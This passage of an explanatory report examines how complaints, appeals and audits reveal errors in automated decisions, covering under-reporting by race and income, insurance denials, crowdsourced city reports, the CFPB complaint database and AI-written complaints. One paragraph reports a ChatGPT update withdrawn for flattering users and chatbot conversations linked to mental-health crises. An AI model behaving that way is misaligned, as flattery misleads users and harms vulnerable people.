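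Auditing favourable decisions doesn't depend on anyone coming forward. In the benefits example, a random audit of 500 approvals would find about 13 wrongful ones before the update and 46 after it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. An agency can find more errors for the same effort by choosing suspicious cases, but the error rate among those cases won't match the rate among all approvals. The UK government plans to save £14.6 billion by 2030–31, partly through targeted case reviews, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). A team that used only such reviews to correct a model would risk making the model too strict, so the team would need to audit refusals as well.

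## Who complains and who stays silent

People who gain from an error seldom report it. Many people harmed by one also stay silent, and some groups report far less than others. Suppose a lender receives 60 complaints from one district and 30 from another with the same number of applicants. Its model may have made half as many errors in the second district, or people there may be half as likely to complain about an error. To tell which, researchers need an independent list of the people harmed or another way to measure the reporting rate.

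### Comparing complaints with lists of victims

*Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) covers nine consumer-protection cases for which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where Raval was an economist, had the company's own customer records. Raval treated these customers as the victims and compared them with people who had complained about the same company to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles consumer complaints. The version published in a journal in 2020 reached the same conclusions.

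Losses in these cases ranged from the $30 to $40 that one company took from payday loan applicants to the thousands of dollars that victims lost to business-coaching schemes. Complaint rates ranged from 0.35 to 144 per 1,000 victims, so the number of complaints about a company was a very poor guide to how many people it had harmed.

In the payday-loan case, zip codes where most residents were Black produced about 31% fewer complaints per victim than the national average. Complaints per person there were 82% above average, but victims per person were 162% above it. Without the victim lists, the high complaint rate might have suggested that people there complain readily.

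Raval then fitted a model to all nine cases, letting an area's racial make-up, income, age, education and other characteristics affect the number of victims and the number of complaints separately. Complaints per victim fell by 61% as the share of Black residents rose from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. Doubling the median income raised complaints per victim by 31%. The effect of education was too small to distinguish from zero. When Raval analysed the nine cases one at a time, the effect of the share of Black residents was statistically significant in six, and that of the share of Hispanic residents in five.

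People in these areas may have complained less because they were less likely to know about the fraud or where to report it. Raval doubts this, because the gap was also large among victims who had lost $2,000 or more. They must have noticed, and they had good reason to find out where to complain, though the data can't rule out that some tried and failed. Raval thinks a lack of trust in other people is a more likely explanation. In a national survey, 39% of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents. Distrust of government doesn't seem to be the reason. Black and Hispanic respondents trusted officials at least as much as white respondents did, and complaints to the private bureaus showed the same gap. Raval calls the evidence for the trust explanation limited.

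Raval's study compares areas rather than individuals, so it can't show whether the Black residents of a mostly Black zip code complained less than their neighbours. Some customers on the lists may also have been satisfied with what they bought. The study includes only companies with at least 150 complaints, which leaves out any fraud whose victims hardly complained.

### Mixed evidence from other complaints

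Garrett and Toumanoff, by contrast, found no strong link between race and complaining, according to *Unhappy customers* (2010), a summary of their research. They matched census data with more than 24,000 complaints made to Better Business Bureaus. Age and education also had no strong link with complaining, but people with lower incomes and people in rural areas were less likely to complain.

The two studies may be compatible, because Garrett and Toumanoff had no list of victims. If a group suffers twice as much fraud as average but is half as likely to report it, its complaints per person will be average. Similarly, Raval found in national data for 2015 that heavily Black areas had only slightly more complaints per person than areas with few Black residents, but estimated, after correcting for differences in reporting, that they had more than three times as much fraud. That estimate assumes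 that people report other frauds in the same pattern as the nine in the study.

Surveys avoid the problem of comparing areas because individuals report their own experience. Keith Anderson, also at the FTC, analysed fraud surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. According to the abstract, posted by Public Citizen, victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of cases. More educated victims complained more often. Latino victims complained less often than others, but the differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall.

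Most of those complaints went to sellers, manufacturers or payment companies. Only 4.8% of victims complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, and Raval counted only those complaints. With so few official complaints, a survey could easily miss a large difference between groups, and it also leaves out people who never noticed the fraud. Low income is the most consistent predictor of not complaining to official bodies, while the evidence on race and education depends on how researchers measured them.

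### Who contests an insurance denial

Income also affects who appeals against health insurers. Miranda Yaver surveyed 1,340 American adults and interviewed 110 patients, doctors and former insurance executives for *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024). Less affluent people were significantly less likely to appeal. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It* puts the gap at 9 percentage points between someone earning $25,000 a year and someone earning $100,000. People who underestimated the chance of winning were also less likely to appeal.

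Insurance records support the finding on income. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* describes a study by Michal Horný and colleagues of 51,299 denied claims from privately insured adults. Claims from households with incomes below $50,000 were less likely to be contested and less likely to succeed. But the difference in final outcomes was small. OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025) reports that about 48% of low-income households' denials were overturned, compared with 52% for households with incomes above $100,000. Education made no detectable difference.

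Black, Hispanic and other minority patients generally contested fewer denials but won more often when they did. Horný and colleagues suggest that some may have contested only denials that were plainly wrong. If so, a high overturn rate in one group could mean that its members never appealed many weaker but still valid cases. Yaver found that Black patients on Medicaid were less likely to win, so the pattern may depend on the type of insurance.

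Groups that contest fewer denials may also receive more of them. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* found that insurers denied 2.11% of claims from households earning under $30,000 and 1.02% from those earning $100,000 or more. The rates were 2.04% for Black patients, 2.44% for Hispanic patients and 1.13% for white patients. Some of these denials were presumably correct, so the figures don't measure error rates.

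Surveys and insurers' records give very different appeal rates. In the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, about half of privately insured adults whose household had received a denial in the past year said they had appealed. Horný and Hoagland (2026), in *Health Insurance Claim Denials*, cite records showing that people with individual plans appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. The survey also covers employers' plans and counts people instead of claims, and some respondents may have counted a phone call as an appeal. Most respondents came from a panel with a 2.5% response rate, so people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part. The survey is more useful for the reasons people gave for not appealing. Many thought it would make no difference, doubted they had the right to appeal, or didn't know whom to contact.

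### Doctors, lawyers and campaign groups

Patients often rely on a doctor's office to contest a denial, and insurance records often can't show whether the patient or the office contested it. One man in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups planned to ask his physiotherapist to resubmit a request with a better argument. In NEPM's *Low income patients more likely to have health claims denied, research finds* (2025), Horný contrasts hospitals that have large billing teams with practices where one overwhelmed person does all the billing.

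In *Variation in medical claim denials*, Weinreb and Landon (2026) tested whether providers that serve many poor patients get worse results. They analysed 234 million claims from 2019 and defined "safety-net" providers as the fifth of clinicians and hospitals with the highest shares of low-income patients. The percentages in the table are weighted by the price of the service.

| Type of claim | Denied at first: safety-net | Denied at first: others | Denials reversed: safety-net | Denials reversed: others |
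|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' and other clinicians' services | 13.6% | 9.2% | 46.2% | 51.3% |
| Hospital stays | 18.3% | 14.7% | 64.0% | 70.7% |
| Hospital outpatient care | 13.3% | 12.9% | 57.8% | 50.9% |

Safety-net providers had more denials in every category and won back a smaller share in two of the three categories. Weak billing departments could explain this, but the outpatient results don't fit. Weinreb and Landon didn't have the insurers' reasons for the denials, so safety-net providers may also have submitted more claims that insurers were right to deny.

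Lawyers can bring cases that individuals couldn't manage alone, but they presumably prefer cases that involve large losses or faults affecting many people. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit, for example, seek to represent a class of patients. A patient with a $400 claim would struggle to find a lawyer. Yaver recommends changing the federal law on employers' health plans so that wrongly denied patients can recover damages and legal fees, which would make smaller cases worth taking.

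Campaign groups can draw attention to people who rarely complain. They can also make one type of error look unusually common, as the three organisations that brought many of Appeals Centre Europe's disputes may have done. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe two projects that collected evidence from many people about one system. The non-profit Mozilla gave volunteers a browser extension for reporting YouTube recommendations they regretted, and found that people who didn't speak English were affected most. FairFare collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers, who used the results to organise and influence legislation. An organisation that receives complaints should record who filed each one, because 500 complaints from one campaign are not comparable with 500 independent complaints.

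### Estimating reporting from duplicates

A list of victims is rarely available, but *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) presents a way to study reporting without one. It uses residents' reports to New York's parks department about street trees. When a tree falls and nobody reports it, the city has no record of it. But when several people report the same tree, the first report establishes that the problem exists, and the later ones show how quickly people report such problems.

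The method works as follows:

1. Group all reports about the same incident.
2. Start a clock at the first report, without counting that report.
3. Stop the clock when the city inspects or works on the tree, or after a fixed period, such as 100 days.
4. Count the further reports that arrived while the clock was running.
5. Add up the further reports and the time for all similar incidents, and divide:

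reports per day = further reports ÷ days observed

The method assumes that people report an incident independently and at a steady average rate. The expected wait for the first report therefore equals the expected wait for the next one, which in days is 1 divided by the average number of reports per day. The observation period can't simply end at the second report, because the number of reports counted between the first and second would always be zero.

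Suppose the city watches ten fallen trees in each of two districts for a total of 100 days after their first reports. It receives 20 further reports in District A and five in District B. People in A therefore make 0.2 reports a day about each tree and take an average of five days to report one. In B the figures are 0.05 reports a day and 20 days. If someone clears a fallen tree after ten days whether or not anyone reports it, then

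chance of at least one report = 1 − e^(−reports per day × days the problem lasts)

The city hears about 86% of fallen trees in District A and 39% in District B. If the same number of trees fell in each district, it would hear about more than twice as many in A.

Liu and colleagues used a regression to compare similar incidents in different places, taking account of the tree's size and condition and the risk it posed. They estimated these average delays before the first report:

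| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots damaging a pavement or sewer | 111 days | 221 days |

People in downtown Manhattan reported similar incidents at about three times the rate of people in Queens. Reporting was faster in areas with more residents, higher incomes, more graduates and a larger white population. The link with race was modest, with reporting about 6% faster where the white share was one standard deviation higher. In Chicago, areas with larger Black populations also reported more slowly, but some other demographic patterns differed from New York's.

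The researchers tested the method on incidents from a storm, because they knew roughly when it had brought the trees down. When they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88, compared with only 0.20 for individual incidents. The method is therefore much better at comparing types of incident or neighbourhoods than at estimating when a single tree fell.

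This method is less useful for decisions about individuals. A wrongful loan refusal usually has one victim, so no independent witnesses will report it again. Liu and colleagues warn that the method doesn't easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat. It could work better for a harmful post that thousands of people see or a software bug that many users encounter, if the operator keeps the duplicate reports. Even in New York, the main model estimated that about two-thirds of tree incidents could only have produced one report, for example because a resident wanted a particular tree pruned.

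### Testing whether a group reports too often

Dai, Gradu and colleagues test whether any group sends more reports than its size would predict. The test requires each group's share of the people the system affects and its share of the reports. If a group makes up 20% of loan applicants and 35% of complainants, it is over-represented by a factor of 35 ÷ 20, or 1.75.

This could mean that the group suffers more harm, or that it makes more reports for each harm. The two factors multiply:

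over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's report-to-incidence ratio divided by the ratio for the whole population. If a group is over-represented by at least β and its relative reporting is at most b, then

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. The researchers must assume a value for b because it can't be estimated from the reports.

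The test can run continuously as reports arrive. One version works like a gambler who repeatedly bets that the next report will come from a given group. If the group's true share of reports is at most β times its population share, the gambler can't expect to make money, so very large winnings are strong evidence that the share is higher. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the overall chance of a false alarm, the test flags a group once the winnings reach 290 times the original stake.

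Dai, Gradu and colleagues first tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Later research confirmed that young men were at the greatest risk. The researchers had the advantage of knowing which side effect to look for, although doctors had already begun to publish case reports about it.

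They then used 2019 mortgage data from three large US lenders. They defined harm as refusing a mortgage to an applicant with a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. No complaints database existed, so they simulated reports from refused applicants in three ways. The table shows averages over 100 random orderings of the reports.

| Who is likeliest to report | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | Flagged group's true relative risk | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | Flagged group's true relative risk |
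|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with the worst finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups with well above average risk even when most reports came from people with poor finances. But the mathematical guarantee was often weaker than the results. When applicants with the worst finances reported most, one group's relative reporting was 2.7. A safe value of b would then be 2.7, and an over-representation of 1.8 would guarantee a relative risk of only 0.67, which is no evidence of extra harm. Reporting in the simulation also depended only on applicants' finances. No group stayed silent because it distrusted the process, so the results don't show how the test would handle the pattern Raval found.

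The test can miss a harmed group that rarely reports. If a group makes up 20% of applicants, suffers twice the average harm and reports half as often as average, it will send 20% of the reports. Its over-representation is then 1, and more data wouldn't change that. A group that reports 39% as often as average would need about 4.5 times the average risk to reach 1.75. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, but not being flagged isn't evidence that a group is safe.

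### Which faults get fixed first

Suppose a model has two faults. One causes 1,000 errors for people who report 10% of them, and the other causes 2,000 errors for people who report 2%. The developers receive 100 complaints about the first fault and 40 about the second, so they fix the first. Complaints fall by 71%, but errors fall by only a third, and all the remaining errors affect the group that reports fewer of them.

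City services have the same problem. Agostini, Pierson and Garg warn in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* that a city acting only on reports will systematically neglect the neighbourhoods that report less. *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, a study of heating problems in New York, notes that most building inspections follow complaints. An unreported fault is therefore less likely to appear in the data or be repaired promptly. A model trained on those data to choose buildings for inspection would probably repeat the neglect.

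OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the flattering ChatGPT update after complaints spread online may be another example. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that seemed to follow long conversations with the chatbot, but their accounts didn't lead to a similarly quick change. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest this was partly because the accounts appeared as individual stories, with no mechanism to combine them. They acknowledge that the problem was also harder to solve, since withdrawing one update wouldn't have fixed it.

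### Outreach, easier filing and automatic review

One response is to give more weight to complaints from groups that seldom complain. Raval estimates that complaints from majority-Black areas should count about twice as much as those from a typical area. Weighting can correct a total, but it also magnifies random variation in small counts, and it can't reveal a type of error that nobody in the group reported.

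Outreach can bring in some of the missing reports. Telling people that they can appeal, and how often appeals succeed, addresses two of the reasons patients gave for staying silent. State programmes that help patients contest denials recovered more than $18 million in their first year of federal funding, according to the Commonwealth Fund. This is good evidence that the help benefits those who get it, but it doesn't show whether the programmes reached people who would otherwise have stayed silent. If Raval is right about trust, information alone will have a limited effect, and outreach may work better through organisations that people already know.

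Horný recommends an online form that patients can complete at any hour, because many low-paid workers can't spend an hour on the phone during a shift. Chatbots that draft complaints could reduce the work further. But easier filing may leave the gap between groups unchanged. In the two-fault example, a form that doubled everyone's reporting would bring the developers 200 complaints about the smaller fault and 80 about the larger one. Outreach that raised only the quieter group's reporting, from 2% to 6%, would bring 100 complaints about the smaller fault and 120 about the larger one, so the developers would see which was worse.

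More reports help only if someone acts on them. In the Bronx, residents reported the most dangerous trees quickly, but the city was slow to deal with them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the parks department inspect areas with low reporting without waiting for calls, and prioritize incidents that probably began long before anyone reported them. The department was considering both changes.

Automatic review removes the need to complain only if it starts early enough. Medicare Advantage's automatic outside review doesn't help patients who never made the first appeal. An insurer could instead review a random sample of denials from each group of patients. If 10% of one group's denials were wrongful and 20% of another's, samples of 200 from each would contain about 20 and 40 wrongful denials, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. An insurer that doesn't record patients' race or income could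 sample by postcode, although this, like Raval's study, would compare areas rather than individual patients.

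## Public complaint databases as outside evidence of algorithmic harm

Companies rarely let outsiders read the complaints they receive. When a regulator publishes complaints, anyone can compare firms, check whether other people have had the same problem and look for faults that several firms share. In the United States, the road-safety agency publishes drivers' complaints about cars, the Food and Drug Administration publishes reports about medical devices, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes complaints about banks, lenders, debt collectors and credit bureaus. The CFPB changed its complaint system several times in 2026, which has made its figures harder to interpret.

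### How a complaint moves through the CFPB

Consumers choose a product and an issue from lists, then describe the problem in their own words. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the agency forwarded 90% of the complaints it received in 2025 to the companies concerned, referred 3% to other regulators and judged 7% not actionable. Companies have 15 calendar days to respond, or up to 60 if they need longer, and must choose a category for their response.

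| Company's response in 2025 | Share of complaints |
|---|---|
| Explanation only | 53% |
| Non-monetary relief, such as correcting a credit report or restoring access to an account | 37% |
| Administrative response, for example because the company suspects fraud | 9% |
| Monetary relief | Under 1% |

How a company categorises a complaint can keep it out of public view. The CFPB doesn't publish complaints that a company returns because it suspects the consumer of fraud, because an unauthorised third party was involved or because the matter is in court. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints for suspected fraud in 2025, and a single nationwide credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of them. That bureau may receive more fraudulent complaints than its rivals, but it may also apply the label more readily. In June 2026 the CFPB said that companies used these administrative categories differently.

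### What is missing for judging a model

The CFPB's complaint database doesn't include the number of customers or decisions behind the complaints. By 2020, the CFPB was warning users that the data are not a statistical sample and that a company with more customers may get more complaints. Complaints per resident can also mislead. In 2025, people in Georgia filed about 22 times as many complaints per resident as people in Vermont, based on 2020 census populations, but financial firms are unlikely to have treated them 22 times as badly. Some of the gap could come from differences in who complains, and some from the complaint form, which lets a consumer complain about up to four companies at once. If a lender wrongly reports a missed payment to all three large credit bureaus, that one mistake can become four complaints, one about the lender and one about each bureau.

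No field in the complaint record shows whether software made the decision, let alone which model or version. A person refused a loan may not know either. The complainant's description is sometimes the only clue, for example when a customer mentions arguing with a chatbot.

Nobody checks whether most of the allegations are true. The company's response is weak evidence of whether they are, because a credit bureau may remove a disputed item that it can't verify, even if the item is accurate. Companies have also used different definitions of "non-monetary relief". The Federal Reserve OIG (2015), the inspector general that oversees the CFPB, recommended that the agency monitor whether companies' responses matched the definitions. The CFPB's reviews found that when companies chose the wrong category, they most often chose "explanation" for consumers who had received relief.

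### The surge in credit-reporting complaints

| Year | Complaints to the CFPB |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

About 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reports and similar consumer reports. The CFPB's figures imply that complaints about everything else also roughly quadrupled, from about 198,000 in 2019 to 829,000 in 2025. Part of that increase also stems from credit reporting, which the agency says was a principal reason for the rise in complaints about debt collectors.

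The CFPB attributes the surge partly to credit-repair firms, which charge people to improve their credit scores and use the complaint system to challenge accurate but damaging information. It also cites social media influencers who encourage followers to complain and AI tools that write and submit complaints on people's behalf. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, instead sees the surge as a sign of how many credit reports contain errors.

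The numbers of corrections partly support each side. The three large bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, closed 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. These closures rose about 60% while credit-reporting complaints roughly doubled, so a smaller share of complaints probably led to a change, which fits the CFPB's account. But about 800,000 more complaints led to a change than in 2024, which would be surprising if nearly all the additional complaints were baseless.

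### The changes of 2026

| Date | What the CFPB changed | Likely effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| February | Notices tell people to dispute errors with the credit bureau first and wait 45 days. People must also attest that their complaint is true. | Fewer and later complaints about credit reports |
| June | People who open an online account must verify an email address and a mobile phone. Companies get new instructions on labelling their responses. | Fewer automated complaints, but also fewer from people without a mobile phone. Relief rates from before and after are hard to compare. |
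| August | The agency stops publishing consumers' descriptions and its charts of the data. | Outsiders can still count new complaints but can't read them |

Sources disagree about which complaints the February notices cover. The law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*, thought they applied only to complaints about errors in credit reports. According to NCLC's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, people see them before complaining about anything, including mortgages. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the CFPB has proposed cutting its complaint staff by 40% from the level at the start of 2025.

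Industry groups had asked for many of these changes. In American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*, a bankers' association describes growing numbers of identically worded complaints and credit-repair firms that pose as individual consumers. Each complaint creates work for the credit bureaus, which the CFPB expects to reinvestigate the disputed information. The bureaus' trade association also wanted to limit how many consumers can complain from one internet address. Chi Chi Wu of NCLC replied that this would block people who use a library computer or get help from a credit counsellor.

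The rule about disputing errors first may do little to separate genuine complaints from bogus ones. In 88% of credit-reporting complaints that companies answered in 2025, consumers said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company, which is roughly what the notices ask. The CFPB notes that companies' records give different rates. If those records are right, the notices may turn away many people, including some with real errors on their reports.

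### The end of published descriptions

For more than a decade, consumers could choose to have their complaint descriptions published. The CFPB ended this on 14 August 2026, arguing that the descriptions are unverified, one-sided and come from an unrepresentative group, so they can mislead readers and harm companies' reputations (CFPB, 2026). The American Financial Services Association, a trade group for lenders, had asked the agency to stop publishing them months earlier, according to JD Supra's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) adds that some people complained about the wrong company and that campaigners and politicians often treated complaints as verified.

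Consumer groups and some people in the industry object to the CFPB's removal of complaint data from its public database. NCLC argues in *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* that the public needs this data to hold companies to account. Pluta (2026) also objects to the removal in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*. Tal (2026) argues in *CFPB's removal of customer complaint data is a major mistake* that financial firms will lose useful business intelligence.

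The CFPB is right that complainants are unrepresentative, so complaint counts should not be treated as error rates. But that is a weaker reason to withhold the text, because a reader can use a description to see what kind of fault a customer is alleging and judge whether the account is plausible, without assuming that it is typical. Withholding the text is especially unhelpful for studying models, because no other field would reveal that a chatbot or an automated decision was involved. Regulators can still read new complaints, and the agency has moved the older descriptions to a public reading room.

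### How many complaints AI helps to write

*The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) examined 1,134,512 published complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. The researchers used Winston AI, a commercial detector, to estimate the probability that AI had written each one. The scores clustered above 99% and below 5%, so they counted a complaint as likely AI-written only if it scored at least 99%. Almost none did before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the share had reached 9.8% by March 2024.

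In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated what mixture of human and AI sentences would best explain the language in a large collection of complaints, without classifying individual complaints. For August 2024, they estimated that 17.7% of sentences were AI-written. This isn't directly comparable with the 9.8%, which is a share of whole complaints from an earlier month.

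Liang and colleagues consider their figure of 17.7% a lower bound, because their method can't reliably detect AI text that a person has heavily edited. But their tests suggest that the method overstates the AI text it can detect. For collections in which AI had written exactly 15% and 17.5% of the text, it estimated 17.1% and 19.4%. Correcting for this would lower the 17.7% to about 16%, before adding whatever the method missed.

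Both studies end in 2024, before complaints doubled again, so they don't measure how much AI contributed to the surge. A complaint written with AI may also be genuine. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI text from areas with fewer graduates, which would make sense if people were using it to explain real problems they found hard to put into words. Researchers can't repeat either study on complaints filed since the August change without access to the text.

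### Whether AI-written complaints win more relief

Among complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, companies gave some form of relief in 49.3% of those that Shin and colleagues classed as likely AI-written and 39.9% of those classed as likely human-written. In the year before the release, the overall rate was 32.5%, according to an earlier version of the study. Since even the likely human-written complaints did better than that, something besides AI was also raising the rate.

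People who use AI may also differ from those who don't. To account for this, the researchers used two features of each complainant's area that predicted AI use: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. If these features affect relief only through AI use, they can be used to separate AI's effect from that of complainants' other characteristics. With this method, called instrumental variables, the researchers estimated that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). The results also suggested that people who used AI would otherwise have been less likely than average to get relief.

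The main weakness is the assumption that the two features have no other effect on relief. Shin and colleagues tested it on 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found no detectable link between the features and relief. This supports the assumption but can't rule out a link that appeared later. For example, credit-repair firms might have started using ChatGPT and recruiting customers in the same areas. The public data also don't identify individual consumers, so the researchers couldn't tell whether many complaints came from one person.

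Three experiments with 1,010 people avoided this problem. ChatGPT edited real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Participants then imagined handling complaints for a financial company and rated how likely they would be to offer money, on a scale from 1 to 7. Editing raised the rating by about 0.3 points in the first two experiments and by 0.17 in the third, where the edited versions were no longer than the originals. In a pilot study, participants had rated complaints that had actually won money 0.53 points higher than those that hadn't, so the effect of better writing alone was roughly a third to three-fifths the size of that gap.

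This makes relief a less reliable label for errors. If two customers have the same wrong charge and only one writes well, the company may refund that customer and send the other an explanation. Counting only complaints that received relief would then miss the second customer's error. Shin and colleagues recommend that agencies build AI help into their complaint forms and check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike.

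### What happens when complaining gets cheaper

AI makes it easier both to report real errors and to challenge correct decisions. Suppose a credit bureau holds 100,000 records, 1,000 of which are wrong, and new tools make people much more willing to complain.

| | Before the tools | After the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong records that people report | 5% | 20% |
| Share of correct records that people contest | 0.1% | 1% |
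| Justified complaints | 50 | 200 |
| Mistaken complaints | 99 | 990 |
| Share of complaints that are justified | 34% | 17% |

Complaints rise eightfold, although the records are as accurate as before. Investigators could find four times as many errors, but they would have to read about six complaints to find each one, up from three. Making it easier to complain can therefore make a database more useful for finding errors but less useful for tracking how common they are.

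Complaints produced with a firm's software also weaken the link between the number of complaints and the number of people who noticed a problem. Like complaints from a single campaign, 200 complaints from one firm's software aren't independent, because they may all use the same template. Verifying identities helps, but any extra step will also put off some people with genuine complaints.

### From complaints to findings

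Complaints usually lead to a finding only after someone with better access investigates. According to *NLP-based detection of systematic anomalies among the narratives of consumer complaints* (2023), US state insurance departments received 259,345 official complaints in 2021, which triggered 1,474 completed examinations of insurers' conduct, or one for every 176 complaints. Examiners can ask an insurer for information that a complaint lacks, such as the full set of decisions and the rules or software behind them. The 1,474 examinations may include some that found no wrongdoing.

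Bank chatbots show why the investigator needs to know which system was involved. Inman's *Regulators are tracking complaints about deficient financial chatbots* (2023) reported that JPMorgan Chase and TD Bank both relied on a supplier called Kasisto, while Wells Fargo's assistant used Google's technology. A customer who got a wrong answer would complain about the bank and probably wouldn't know the supplier's name, so a fault in Kasisto's software could appear in the database as two unrelated groups of complaints. Neither bank would necessarily see the other's complaints, but a regulator could connect them by asking each bank who supplied its chatbot.

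Journalists can also use complaints as leads. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, describes repeatedly using published complaints in ProPublica investigations because customers' accounts often pointed to wider problems. One consumer accused a tribal loan company of loansharking. An accusation like this gives a reporter a company and a practice to investigate, but the reporter still has to check the loan terms and the law.

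News of enforcement can also prompt complaints. The CFPB reports that complaints about current and savings accounts spiked in early 2025 after it announced several enforcement cases. Customers may have recognised their own experience in the news or learned that the agency took complaints. A researcher who read the spike as evidence of a new fault at the banks would have had cause and effect backwards. A company that monitors its own complaints for sudden rises can make the same mistake.

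### Disproportionality analysis

Drug-safety regulators have long worked with reports of suspected side effects, often without knowing how many people took each drug. Disproportionality analysis instead compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular side effect with the share for other drugs. If the share is unusually large, the drug may be causing the side effect.

Analysts can apply the same method to complaints about automated systems. In an invented example, a road-safety agency has 100,400 complaints from drivers, 400 of them about one car model, and wants to know whether that model's automatic braking is faulty.

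| | Unexpected braking | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| All other cars | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

ratio = (60 ÷ 400) ÷ (3,000 ÷ 100,000) = 15% ÷ 3% = 5

The share of complaints that concern braking is five times as large for this model as for other cars. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is about 3.9 to 6.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to investigate further when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4.

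The method doesn't require the number of cars on the road, whereas the test by Dai, Gradu and colleagues requires each group's share of the population. The method also accounts for owners who complain a lot about everything. If this model's owners were twice as likely to report any problem, both numbers in the top row would double and the ratio would still be 5.

The ratio is misleading when people's willingness to complain changes for only one problem. Suppose a news story about braking prompts another 120 owners to report incidents they would otherwise have ignored. Braking then makes up 180 of the model's 520 complaints, and the ratio rises to 11.5, although the car brakes as it did before.

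An unrelated fault can hide the signal. If the model's touchscreen also fails and produces 1,600 complaints, the 60 braking complaints become 3% of 2,000 and the ratio drops to 1. A fault that every manufacturer shares can also be hidden. If all the cars used the same braking software, braking complaints would be equally common for every model, and none would stand out.

The ratio also depends on the comparison group. Cars without automatic braking can't have this fault, so including them would inflate the ratio for any model with automatic braking. The problem is extreme in the CFPB's data because most complaints are about credit reporting. Current and savings accounts made up only 1.6% of all complaints in 2025. A bank that received half its complaints about such accounts would have a ratio of about 30 against the whole database, just because it is a bank. An analyst would need to compare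 it with other banks.

Testing many combinations of company and problem produces false alarms. An analyst who tested 5,000 of them, and flagged any ratio so high that it had only a 2.5% probability of arising by chance, would expect about 125 flags even if nothing was wrong. A high ratio is therefore a reason to examine the system, but it can't by itself establish a cause or an error rate.

The method also needs a category for the fault. Analysts could once create one by searching consumers' descriptions for words such as "chatbot". For new CFPB complaints, outsiders have only the agency's own categories, so a complaint about a chatbot's wrong answers may appear under a heading as broad as "Managing an account".

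## Using changes in complaints and overrides as a warning

An organisation that doesn't know how many errors its model makes can still watch for sudden changes in complaints, appeals or overrides. If people report errors as readily as before, a jump probably means that the system or the cases it handles have changed.

### Why a change can be informative

If people stay as willing as before to report errors and to contest correct decisions, then

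change in complaint rate = (reporting rate − mistaken-report rate) × change in error rate

If the organisation assumes that people are more likely to report an error than to contest a correct decision, it can tell whether errors are rising or falling without knowing either rate.

The size of a jump is harder to interpret. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 decisions are wrong and the organisation receives 118 complaints, 98 of them about correct decisions. If those are weekly figures and errors double to 400, complaints rise to about 136, an increase of only 15%.

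### A weekly control chart

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to separate real changes from random variation. A simple version for appeals works as follows:

1. Choose a period when the system seemed to be working normally, such as 20 weeks, and divide all the appeals by all the decisions open to appeal. This gives the average rate.
2. Calculate the appeal rate for each new week.
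3. Work out the limits within which chance would nearly always keep that week's rate.
4. Investigate any week outside the limits, and any run of eight weeks on the same side of the average.

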